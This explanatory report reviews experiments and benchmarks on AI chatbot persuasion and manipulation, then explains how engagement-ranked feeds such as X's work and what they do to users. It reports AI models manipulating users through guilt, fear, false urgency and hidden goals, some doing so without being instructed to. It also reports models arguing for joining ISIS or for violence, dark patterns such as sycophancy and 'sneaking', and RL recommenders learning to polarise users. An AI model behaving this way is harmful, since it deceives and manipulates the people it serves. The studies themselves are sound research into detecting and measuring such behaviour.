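One British policy question was whether the government should invest in high-speed rail instead of local transport. Participants who favoured high-speed rail by the end could agree to sign a petition and give some of their £3 bonus to a group campaigning for it. In the finance studies, British participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a £1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, people compared a stronger food supplement with a gentler one, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. The researchers had invented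 the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and told participants so afterwards.

People who began on the opposite side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already agreed counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome.

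| Subject and outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: gave money | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
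| Finance: staked their bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

On public policy, both chatbots did better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting signatures, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant. Instructions to manipulate made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. The chatbots had their largest effects in finance, where they also got more people to risk their bonus. There, the instructions to manipulate significantly increased only the share of people who strengthened their view.

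On health, by contrast, the chatbot with only a hidden goal was no better than the cards at getting people to change sides, and was worse at strengthening their views. Instructions to manipulate raised the share who changed sides from 41 to 55 per cent. The cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less helpful than the others, which Akbulut and colleagues think might be a side effect of its safety training.

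Outcomes in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health studies, but fewer of them strengthened their views. These comparisons combine people who saw cards with people who talked to chatbots, so they don't show whether the chatbots had a larger or smaller effect in India.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

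To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, taken from the earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger;
- maligning another group;
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user;
- casting doubt on the user's own perceptions;
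- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other. The second figure is worrying because it suggests that a model may manipulate people when its operator has only given it a goal. The instructions more than tripled the rate of cues, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46 to 49 per cent.

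One likely reason is that ordinary argument did most of the persuading. Even the chatbot told to manipulate used no manipulative cue in about 70 per cent of its replies, and earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying information was more effective than psychological tactics. A guilt trip may add little to a conversation already full of reasons, and might annoy the listener.

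The cues also differed in how they were associated with the outcomes, which a total count of cues would obscure. People changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, but changed their beliefs more where it maligned another group or cast doubt on their environment.

These associations don't show that guilt trips fail or that maligning people works. A chatbot may use guilt trips because the other person is already resisting persuasion. The researchers also tested many associations without correcting for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance.

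The results leave open whether manipulation adds anything. The three-point difference on public policy has a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect could be close to ten points or slightly below zero. The researchers didn't count cues in the finance and health conversations, so they couldn't check whether cues explained the larger effect in health. The chatbot with only a hidden goal was also instructed not to deceive people, which may have affected the results. The experiment does show that a large increase in propensity need not bring a similar increase in efficacy.

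Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome *persuasive* efficacy because good arguments, manipulative cues or both may have changed people's minds. Comparing the chatbots with the cards doesn't separate these causes, since a chatbot can also answer questions and respond to objections. The outcomes aren't necessarily harmful either. Someone who comes to support high-speed rail may have made a good decision, and it would be unethical to cause serious harm to measure it.

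### Hidden goals and psychological tactics

A smaller experiment also found that adding tactics made little difference. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed them with a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, or one with the same kind of goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

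In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 61 per cent of cases when the assistant had only a hidden goal and 60 per cent when it also had the tactics. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 28 per cent in the detailed results, though the paper's abstract gives 36. In the emotional decisions, the rate was about 42 per cent for both manipulative assistants and 13 per cent for the neutral one.

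The tactics may have made some people suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 29 per cent of those who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden goal. Most participants still found both assistants helpful.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot with a bad goal can lead people to bad decisions. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because the assistants differed in both what they recommended and how. A sincere but incompetent financial adviser might also have moved many people towards a harmful option.

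### Benchmarks and attempts to persuade

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so researchers also use benchmarks, standard tests they can run on each new model. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts written to provoke "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. Such patterns appeared in 48 per cent of replies from 14 models, all now old. The rate ranged from 13 per cent for sycophancy (dishonest agreement with the user) to 79 per cent for "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it).

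The prompts were designed to elicit manipulation, so the 48 per cent doesn't estimate how often people meet it in ordinary use. The figure also includes a category for harmful content, such as a story that someone could use as misinformation. A model that writes such a story on request may be helping its user deceive others, but it isn't manipulating the user.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations. The researchers ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios, with another language model playing the user, and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower despite being about as capable, which suggests that capable models needn't be highly manipulative. But the researchers prompted every model with a hidden goal, a description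 of the user's weaknesses and an instruction never to mention the goal. The scores therefore measure how models respond when an operator sets them up to manipulate someone, and a model might behave quite differently without those instructions.

Another approach is to test whether a model will try to persuade people of something harmful at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, instructed models to argue for 600 statements, from harmless facts to incitements to violence. A second model played a sceptical user, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user to join ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini argued that attacking pedestrians with a wrench could be a useful wake-up call.

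Kowal and colleagues count attempts at persuasion rather than successes because a message that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable, and because testing such messages on real people would be unethical. Their definition covers any content that seems meant to influence beliefs or actions, including an honest argument for a harmless fact. The test is therefore useful for finding out which goals a model will pursue, but not whether its methods are manipulative. FAR.AI's later finding that some newer models almost never argue for obviously harmful things is good news about the goals those models will pursue, but it doesn't show whether they use manipulation when they do argue for something.

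### How reliable the judges and simulated users are

All these measures of propensity depend on language models to recognise manipulation, which they do well only in easy cases. Akbulut and colleagues found that their judge model classified about 95 per cent of clear examples correctly. It agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

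However, the human raters may not have been a good standard. On a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement between experts and ordinary raters was slightly below 0.

It isn't surprising that people disagree. One of the cards against high-speed rail included a warning that maintenance could divert money from local buses and trains. The warning is a relevant consideration if the danger is real and an appeal to fear if the writer has exaggerated it, so a judge may need to know about transport budgets to tell which. The judge flagged only 1.9 per cent of replies in simulated conversations where the chatbot's task was to help the user decide, so it doesn't seem to flag replies indiscriminately. The difference between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is probably real, but neither figure is precise.

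Yue and colleagues' instructions to their judge may have inflated its scores. They told it that one extra sympathetic sentence could count as manipulation and that it shouldn't give a zero lightly. The correlation between its scores and human scores was 0.46 after adjustment for how generous each rater was. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the model's scores for emotional blackmail and creating dependence fell, but its score for hiding its influence behind apparent neutrality rose. The judge may have scored real neutrality as hidden influence.

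Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried to identify specific tactics and hidden goals from the text of 100 replies. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a similar scale. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so the team abandoned it.

Simulated users create a different problem. *CogManip* found that higher manipulation scores for the model went with lower resistance from the user (a correlation of −0.89), but this is very weak evidence of how real people would react. The simulated user had instructions to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the chatbot targeted its weaknesses, and the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance.

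Simulated conversations can also give a misleading estimate of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when the model was told to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it wasn't. They think this is mainly because real and simulated people behave differently in conversation, though they were also free to use more aggressive prompts when no real person was at risk. Kowal and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the simulated user changes its mind.

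### Whether the effect survives disclosure

Researchers could look for signs that a change of mind depended on manipulation, instead of counting tactics. One such sign is that the effect disappears when people learn how the chatbot is trying to influence them.

Smith and colleagues tested this with 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. About half of them saw warnings from the third reply onwards. The warnings highlighted manipulative phrases, explained how those phrases might work, and named the goal they served. To avoid relying on a judge, the researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78 per cent.

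The experiment had no group that received warnings while talking to an honest chatbot, and warnings can weaken honest persuasion too, as they did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued with facts but hid its purpose, and disclosure reduced its effect by about half. The experiment's 78 per cent reduction is larger, but the subjects and warnings were too different for a direct comparison.

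A better experiment would randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot arguing for the same conclusion, with or without disclosure. If disclosure reduced the manipulative chatbot's effect much more than the honest one's, that would be evidence that the manipulative chatbot had depended on concealment. Some people should also see honest arguments with false warnings, to measure how much of the loss comes from the warning itself.

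### Whether people endorse the change later

Researchers could also ask people whether they still endorse their new belief once they know how they came to hold it. Smith and colleagues did something similar by revealing the chatbot's hidden goal after the conversation and asking participants to rate its advice again. Ratings fell whether or not participants had seen the warnings, but on three of the five measures they fell further among those who hadn't, presumably because more of them were learning about the manipulation for the first time.

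People made this judgement about the advice shortly after hearing it. It would be more informative to ask them months later whether they were glad to have changed their minds, given how it happened.

Even then, endorsement would be an imperfect test. Tonya might be grateful that Irving manipulated her into staying away from an abusive partner, but that wouldn't make his method honest. Other people might reject a true belief because they resent being tricked into it.

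### Whether people understand the subject better

Finnveden suggests testing people on related questions, which would avoid relying on their feelings about the chatbot. After a conversation about the rail line, researchers could ask the voter what it would cost, who would use it, when the vote is, and what the best argument against it is. A balanced chatbot should improve her answers on both sides of the question. The one-sided leaflet in Case B might teach her a lot about the benefits and nothing about the costs, while the chatbot in Case C would leave her with the wrong date for the vote.

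The quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues measured only whether people got the disputed question right. A voter could reach the right answer about the rail line while becoming more confused about everything else. Researchers would also need to test her knowledge rather than ask whether she had learned anything, since people are poor judges of their own learning.

This test could still miss a guilt trip, which needn't contain any false information. The voter might answer every question correctly and vote yes only because the chatbot had made her feel selfish for hesitating.

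### Whether people move as far as the evidence warrants

Researchers could detect a guilt trip more easily by comparing how far the voter's belief moves with how far the evidence should move it. Suppose they pick three of the ten rail studies at random, and all three favour the line. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the voter starts with even odds and knows how the studies were picked, she should become 77 per cent confident that the line is worth building. If a chatbot presents those studies, makes her feel guilty for hesitating, and leaves her 90 per cent confident, the evidence doesn't justify the last 13 percentage points.

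Few people update their beliefs this precisely, so another group should read the same three studies without a chatbot. Perhaps they become only 60 per cent confident because they don't see how much three independent studies should count. If a chatbot explained this and its readers became 75 per cent confident, it would be more persuasive than the plain text and would bring them closer to the right answer.

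The result depends on which evidence the researchers use as the standard. In Case B, a voter who thinks the five favourable studies are the only ones may respond correctly to what she has seen, but all ten studies together don't justify her confidence. Researchers should therefore compare her confidence with both sets of evidence. Comparing it with the five studies she saw would detect pressure or flattery, and comparing it with all ten would detect misleading selection.

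Both comparisons require researchers to know how much the evidence should count. They can realistically know this for an artificial task or a factual forecast, but it is much harder for a real referendum, because no formula determines how confident the voter should be that shorter journeys are worth higher taxes.

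## How engagement-optimised feeds work and what they do to users

The voter in Case D opens an app, and a program chooses which posts about the rail line she sees and in what order, though she hasn't asked anyone about it. The best-documented program of this kind runs the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter. The company published parts of its ranking code in 2023 and a much fuller version in August 2026.

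### Building one feed

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* is a walk-through of the 2026 code by a writer who read it with the help of AI. Together with what is known about recommendation systems in general, it gives this sequence:

1. **Gathering candidates.** The program collects a few thousand posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers, picked by a model because they resemble things she has responded to.
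2. **Predicting.** For each post, a second model makes about sixty predictions about this particular user, such as the chance that she will like it, reply to it or mute its author, and how many seconds she will look at it.
3. **Weighting.** The program multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. **Ordering.** It adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score, and a stranger's post keeps 75 per cent. Fifty posts survive, and the user gets about 35 of them.
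5. **Recording the response.** The app logs what she does with each post, including how long she looks at it.
6. **Retraining.** Engineers use these records, with those of other users, to update the models that make the predictions.

The last two steps turn the sequence into a loop, because what the voter does tonight affects which posts the program gathers for her tomorrow and what it predicts about them.

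### The ranking formula

The third step is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The sum includes every action the model predicts, with negative weights for actions that count against a post. Social Media Today lists the main weights in the 2026 code, and PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools, lists those from 2023.

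| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Marking "not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | about −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights multiply the *predicted chance* that one user will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. After the 2026 release, people misread them and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Reports need a large weight to affect the score at all because they are far rarer than likes.

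Knowing the weights isn't enough to predict which posts a feed will favour. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute after the 2023 release. The predictions come from models trained on private data, which Twitter did not release. Even when the change in a post's score is known, the change in its audience is hard to predict, because each user's reactions alter what the program shows next. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the 2026 release also left out the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules.

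### An explainer against a provocation

Suppose two posts about the rail line are competing for the top of the voter's feed. One carefully explains the passenger forecasts, and the other says that anyone who opposes the line must hate poor people. The weights below are from the 2026 code, but the predictions are invented, and the example leaves out the other fifty or so.

| Predicted action | Weight | Explainer: prediction | Explainer: points | Provocation: prediction | Provocation: points |
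|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 30 seconds | 0.120 | 15 seconds | 0.060 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.216 |
| **Score** | | | **0.297** | | **0.324** |

The feed ranks the provocation above the explainer, even though the voter is more likely to like the explainer, more likely to share it privately and expected to spend twice as long reading it. The provocation ranks higher because the voter is more likely to reply to it, and furious replies count as much as grateful ones in the formula.

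The provocation wins only narrowly, though. If the chance that she marks it "not interested" were 0.6 per cent instead of 0.5, its score would fall to 0.281 and the explainer would come first. With the 2023 weights, which gave replies far more importance and left out link copying and viewing time, the same predictions would give the provocation a score of 0.75 and the explainer 0.13. Whether an engagement formula favours provocation therefore depends on which actions the company counts, how heavily it weights them, and how accurately the model predicts annoyance.

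### Angry replies as training data

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for this effect in real feeds. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked them about 19 personal values such as tolerance and hedonism, and collected their feeds with a browser extension.

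Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow tended to reflect their values, while the posts X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Replies were a likely reason. They made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but replying was how people most often engaged with posts that went against their values, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, perhaps because they replied more often to posts they disagreed with, or because there was more right-wing content on X to disagree with.

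The researchers only observed people's feeds, so they can't establish that replying caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), and that X had known angry replies were leading to more of it. He said the company had fixed this the month before by giving the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

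The published code is a little different. It raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. If a friend had posted the rail explainer, its score would rise from 0.297 to 0.447, while a stranger's provocation would drop to 0.243 after the discount for strangers. But a friend's provocation would score 1.52. The change favours friends' posts whether they are calm or provocative, so it would reduce ragebait only if most ragebait came from strangers. That is plausible, but the only evidence for the size of the reduction is Bier's statement.

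### Systems that gain by changing what users want

The X formula scores each post by what the user will probably do when she sees it. A system that chose posts to maximise engagement over many sessions might get more engagement by changing the user's tastes than by satisfying them.

Suppose the voter currently watches calm clips about the rail line for 10 minutes a session and angry ones for 8. A system that maximises viewing time in the current session will show her calm clips. But suppose that after five sessions of angry clips, she would develop a taste for them and watch for 14 minutes a session. Over 30 sessions, calm clips would produce 300 minutes of viewing. Angry clips would produce 40 minutes in the first five sessions and 350 in the other 25, or 390 in total. A system that maximises viewing time over all 30 sessions will therefore show her angry clips, accepting less viewing at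 first in order to change what she wants.

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward, so a recommender system can learn to make users angry without anyone programming it to. Evans and Kasirzadeh demonstrated this in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their program recommended political content to simulated users and earned a reward when they engaged. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later ones.

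In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent recommenders from manipulating users' preferences. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then penalised recommenders that pushed preferences too far from a "safe" path, such as how they would have changed without interference. In simulations, the penalised systems avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

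These simulations are good evidence that the incentive exists, but they don't show how strong it is in practice. The researchers chose how easily their simulated users' preferences would change, and real people's preferences may be harder to change. The safe path is also hard to define for someone who has used ranked feeds since age twelve.

The weighted sum that X published doesn't plan ahead like this, but a company can get a similar result without planning software. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that platforms compare ranking algorithms by testing them on different groups of users and seeing which group keeps coming back. If one set of weights makes people want more angry clips and the test runs for long enough, that set may win, even if none of the engineers knows why.

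### Whether users like what they get

Time spent, satisfaction and beliefs can change independently. The voter can spend an hour on a feed and later regret it without changing her view of the rail line, or she can enjoy five minutes that do change her view. The trials of real feeds are easier to interpret if we consider these outcomes separately.

To study user satisfaction, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and rated the emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

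The table gives the main differences between the tweets the algorithm selected and the most recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings of the most recent tweets varied).

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
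| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |

Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Comparing those tweets with the most recent ones available to the same user is more informative than counting angry posts in people's feeds. If she follows angry people, the most recent tweets from them will be angry too, so the difference between the two sets reflects what the algorithm added.

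Twitter's own randomised experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement algorithm than with the chronological feed. Economists would call this a revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what people do. It could be that people secretly enjoy a fight and are embarrassed to admit it in a survey. But slowing down to look at a car crash doesn't show that someone wants more crashes on her way to work. When a person's behaviour and her considered opinion differ, we need a reason to treat the behaviour as the better guide, and platforms' main reason is convenience. Engagement is easy to measure, as Ziv Epstein told Stanford University (2026).

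Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's politics.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to use stated preferences. A language model labels each post with the values it expresses, such as caring or tradition, and users choose how much weight each value gets. The ranking score is still a weighted sum, but the user sets the weights, and they apply to the post's content instead of her predicted reaction to it. Epstein, who also worked on this proposal, told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", though he suspects many people would ask for some variety.

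Another approach is to treat a user's return to the platform as a sign of satisfaction. Milli and colleagues describe a system by Agarwal and colleagues that models return visits in this way. It should do better than counting clicks, since people may click on things they regret. But people also return out of habit, so a feed that was good at forming habits would also appear to satisfy people.

### Whether feeds change political opinions

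The largest trials of replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones found no detectable change in users' political attitudes or hostility towards the other party. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Each platform's trial included more than 20,000 people. Those moved to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

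*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt a common conclusion from the Meta trials, that ranking matters less to politics than critics had feared. The trials switched ranking *off* for people who had used it for years. If a ranked feed changes people mainly when they first start using it, and the changes last, switching it off later would have no effect even if the feed had influenced them a great deal.

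In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on and off, without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed before the study.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Switching it off (percentage points) |
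|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The last row suggests why. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional media, and people who saw its choices began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This is a modest real-world example of a feed changing what its users later see and want.

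The first column comes from only 1,206 people, so the estimates are imprecise. The true effect on policy priorities, for example, could be from about 1 to 9 points. These people were also unusual in using the chronological feed before the trial, when most users stayed with the default. The trial covered one platform in one summer, so it doesn't show that ranking by engagement favours conservatives in general. Different users or ranking weights might push opinion the other way, or not at all.

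Even so, the trial is strong evidence that a feed can change opinions without anyone making an argument to the user. But Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than deeper political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to change. The feed also held people's attention, but had no significant effect on how satisfied they were with their lives.

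A third kind of trial changes only one element of the feed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up for some participants and down for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, these groups' feelings towards the other party became more than 2 points colder and warmer, respectively. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

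Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no effect on dislike of the other party, but both findings could easily be right. Their study switched the whole feed, which changes many things at once, some of which may offset each other, whereas Piccardi and colleagues deliberately changed how much hostility people saw. The result from Piccardi and colleagues also suggests that a platform could reduce hostility a little without giving up ranking.

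### How "addictive" feeds are

Critics often call feeds addictive, but the amount of time people spend on them isn't enough to show this, because people also spend a lot of time on novels and gardening. The word is justified only if something is wrong with how people spend that time, for example if they can't stop when they want to.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) separates two possible problems: habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow, and a lack of self-control, where she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. Habit formation alone isn't necessarily harmful, because a person can be happy with a habit, such as reading the news at breakfast.

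Researchers tested for habit and self-control problems in a randomised experiment with American smartphone users. Some participants were paid to temporarily reduce their social media use. They continued to use it less after the payments stopped, as we would expect if part of their earlier use had been habit. Others received a tool for limiting their future screen time. They used it, and their screen time fell substantially. This is evidence of a self-control problem, because people who were already spending as long as they wanted on an app would have no reason to restrict themselves.

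Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The figure depends on the model's assumptions. By this estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend about 69 if she could stick to her own plans. The estimate is lower than many critics of social media would expect, and it implies that most use isn't compulsive in this sense.

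Psychologists more often use questionnaires. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale asks how often in the past year people have:

- thought a lot about social media;
- felt an urge to use it more and more;
- used it to forget their problems;
- tried to cut down and failed;
- become restless when they couldn't use it;
- used it so much that it harmed their work or studies.

The questions come from research on drug and gambling addiction, and people answer each on a scale from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). The answers can help identify people who are struggling. But a high score probably does not always indicate addiction, because the score counts enthusiasm as well as harm. Neither of the main manuals for diagnosing mental disorders includes social media addiction, although the World Health Organization's manual includes gaming disorder.

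Satchell and colleagues (2021) illustrated this objection in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* by rewording questions from popular social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends in person. The usual scoring methods classed 69 per cent of their 807 participants as addicted to their friends. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of how many people are addicted to social media when they rely on such scales alone. Some people may still have a serious problem, and the questions about failing to cut down and damaging one's work are much harder to dismiss than the one about thinking about social media a lot.

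Neither approach isolates the effect of ranking. People may overuse an app because of its notifications or endless scrolling, or because all their friends are on it, and Allcott and colleagues didn't vary how the apps ordered their posts. The Meta trials did vary the order, and people spent less time on the apps when the feed was chronological, but that could be because they were less hooked or because the feed was more boring.

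In a better trial, researchers would ask people each morning how long they planned to spend on the app, then compare those plans with their actual use on ranked and chronological feeds. Suppose the rail voter plans to spend 20 minutes a day but spends 45 with the ranked feed and 30 with the chronological one. Ranking would then account for 15 of her 25 unplanned minutes. The researchers should also ask her in the evening whether she was glad she stayed longer, because she might have stayed up to finish an excellent explanation of the passenger forecasts.

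## How optimising for attention differs from presenting evidence

The clips in Case D may contain good arguments about the rail line, but they are in the voter's feed because a program predicted she would watch them. The table compares the feed with the balanced chatbot in Case A and the one-sided advocate in Case B.

| | Case A: balanced chatbot | Case B: one-sided advocate | Case D: engagement-optimised feed |
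|---|---|---|---|
| Does it advance a claim? | Several, on both sides | Yes, that the line is worth building | The clips do, but the ordering doesn't |
| Can she inspect the reasons? | Yes | Yes, except those he left out | She can inspect those in a clip, but not why she is seeing that clip |
| What counts as success? | Ideally, an accurate and useful answer | A yes vote | Viewing time, replies and other engagement |
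| Does anyone intend the belief that results? | No | Yes, the advocate | Perhaps the people who made the clips, but not the company |
| Can she answer back? | Yes | Yes, if she meets him | Yes, but the program treats her answer as engagement |
| Does success depend on truth? | To a large extent | To some extent | Only if the truth holds her attention |

Wanting someone to believe something doesn't make influencing them worse. The advocate wants the voter to support the train line and can still be honest with her, while the company running the feed may have no opinion about it.

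A more important difference is how each responds to an objection. Suppose the voter replies to a provocative clip by pointing out that its passenger figures are wrong. The chatbot or the advocate could correct the figures or defend them. The feed's program records only that she replied, not what she said, and becomes more likely to show her similar clips.

The feed can also undermine her judgement without making her reason badly. Suppose people upload 100 accurate clips about the line and 100 inaccurate ones, and the voter believes 60 per cent of the accurate clips she sees and 30 per cent of the inaccurate ones. If she saw 15 of each, she would believe 9 accurate clips and 4 or 5 inaccurate ones, so about two-thirds of what she believed would be true. But if the inaccurate clips are more startling, the feed might show her 20 of those and only 10 accurate ones. She would then believe 6 of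 each. The selection has cancelled out her ability to tell them apart. (If the accurate clips were the startling ones, the feed would help her instead.)

A voter can correct for a one-sided advocate more easily than for a feed that optimises for attention. If she knows how many studies of railways there are, she can infer that the ones the advocate left out were unfavourable to the advocate's case. If a study is missing from her feed, she can infer only that the program predicted she wouldn't engage with it, which is very little evidence about railways.

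### Whether the feed manipulates her

Two other feeds help test arguments about Case D. The first is watched by a retired joiner who asked for woodworking videos and understands how the ranking works. He watches for an hour each evening and is glad afterwards. The second is run by an owner who supports the rail line and secretly raises the score of every clip in favour of it.

The main obstacle to calling the feed in Case D manipulative is that nobody seems to be manipulating anyone. *Online Manipulation*, a chapter by Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk, describes an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron. Someone apologises for manipulating you, but adds that she didn't mean to and didn't know she was doing it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that manipulation requires intention.

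One reply is that a group can manipulate people without any member planning it. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise a chapter by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt that treats manipulation by engagement-maximising systems as emergent, and closer to collective action than to one person's scheme. In Case D, engineers set the weights, clip makers learn what spreads, and viewers reply to whatever annoys them.

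Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, replies differently by asking whether the voter has been *manipulated* rather than whether anyone manipulated her. On his account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's belief that his wife is unfaithful would still be manipulated if Iago were a robot, or if she really had been unfaithful. If Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream, his mistake would be tragic, but nobody would call it manipulated.

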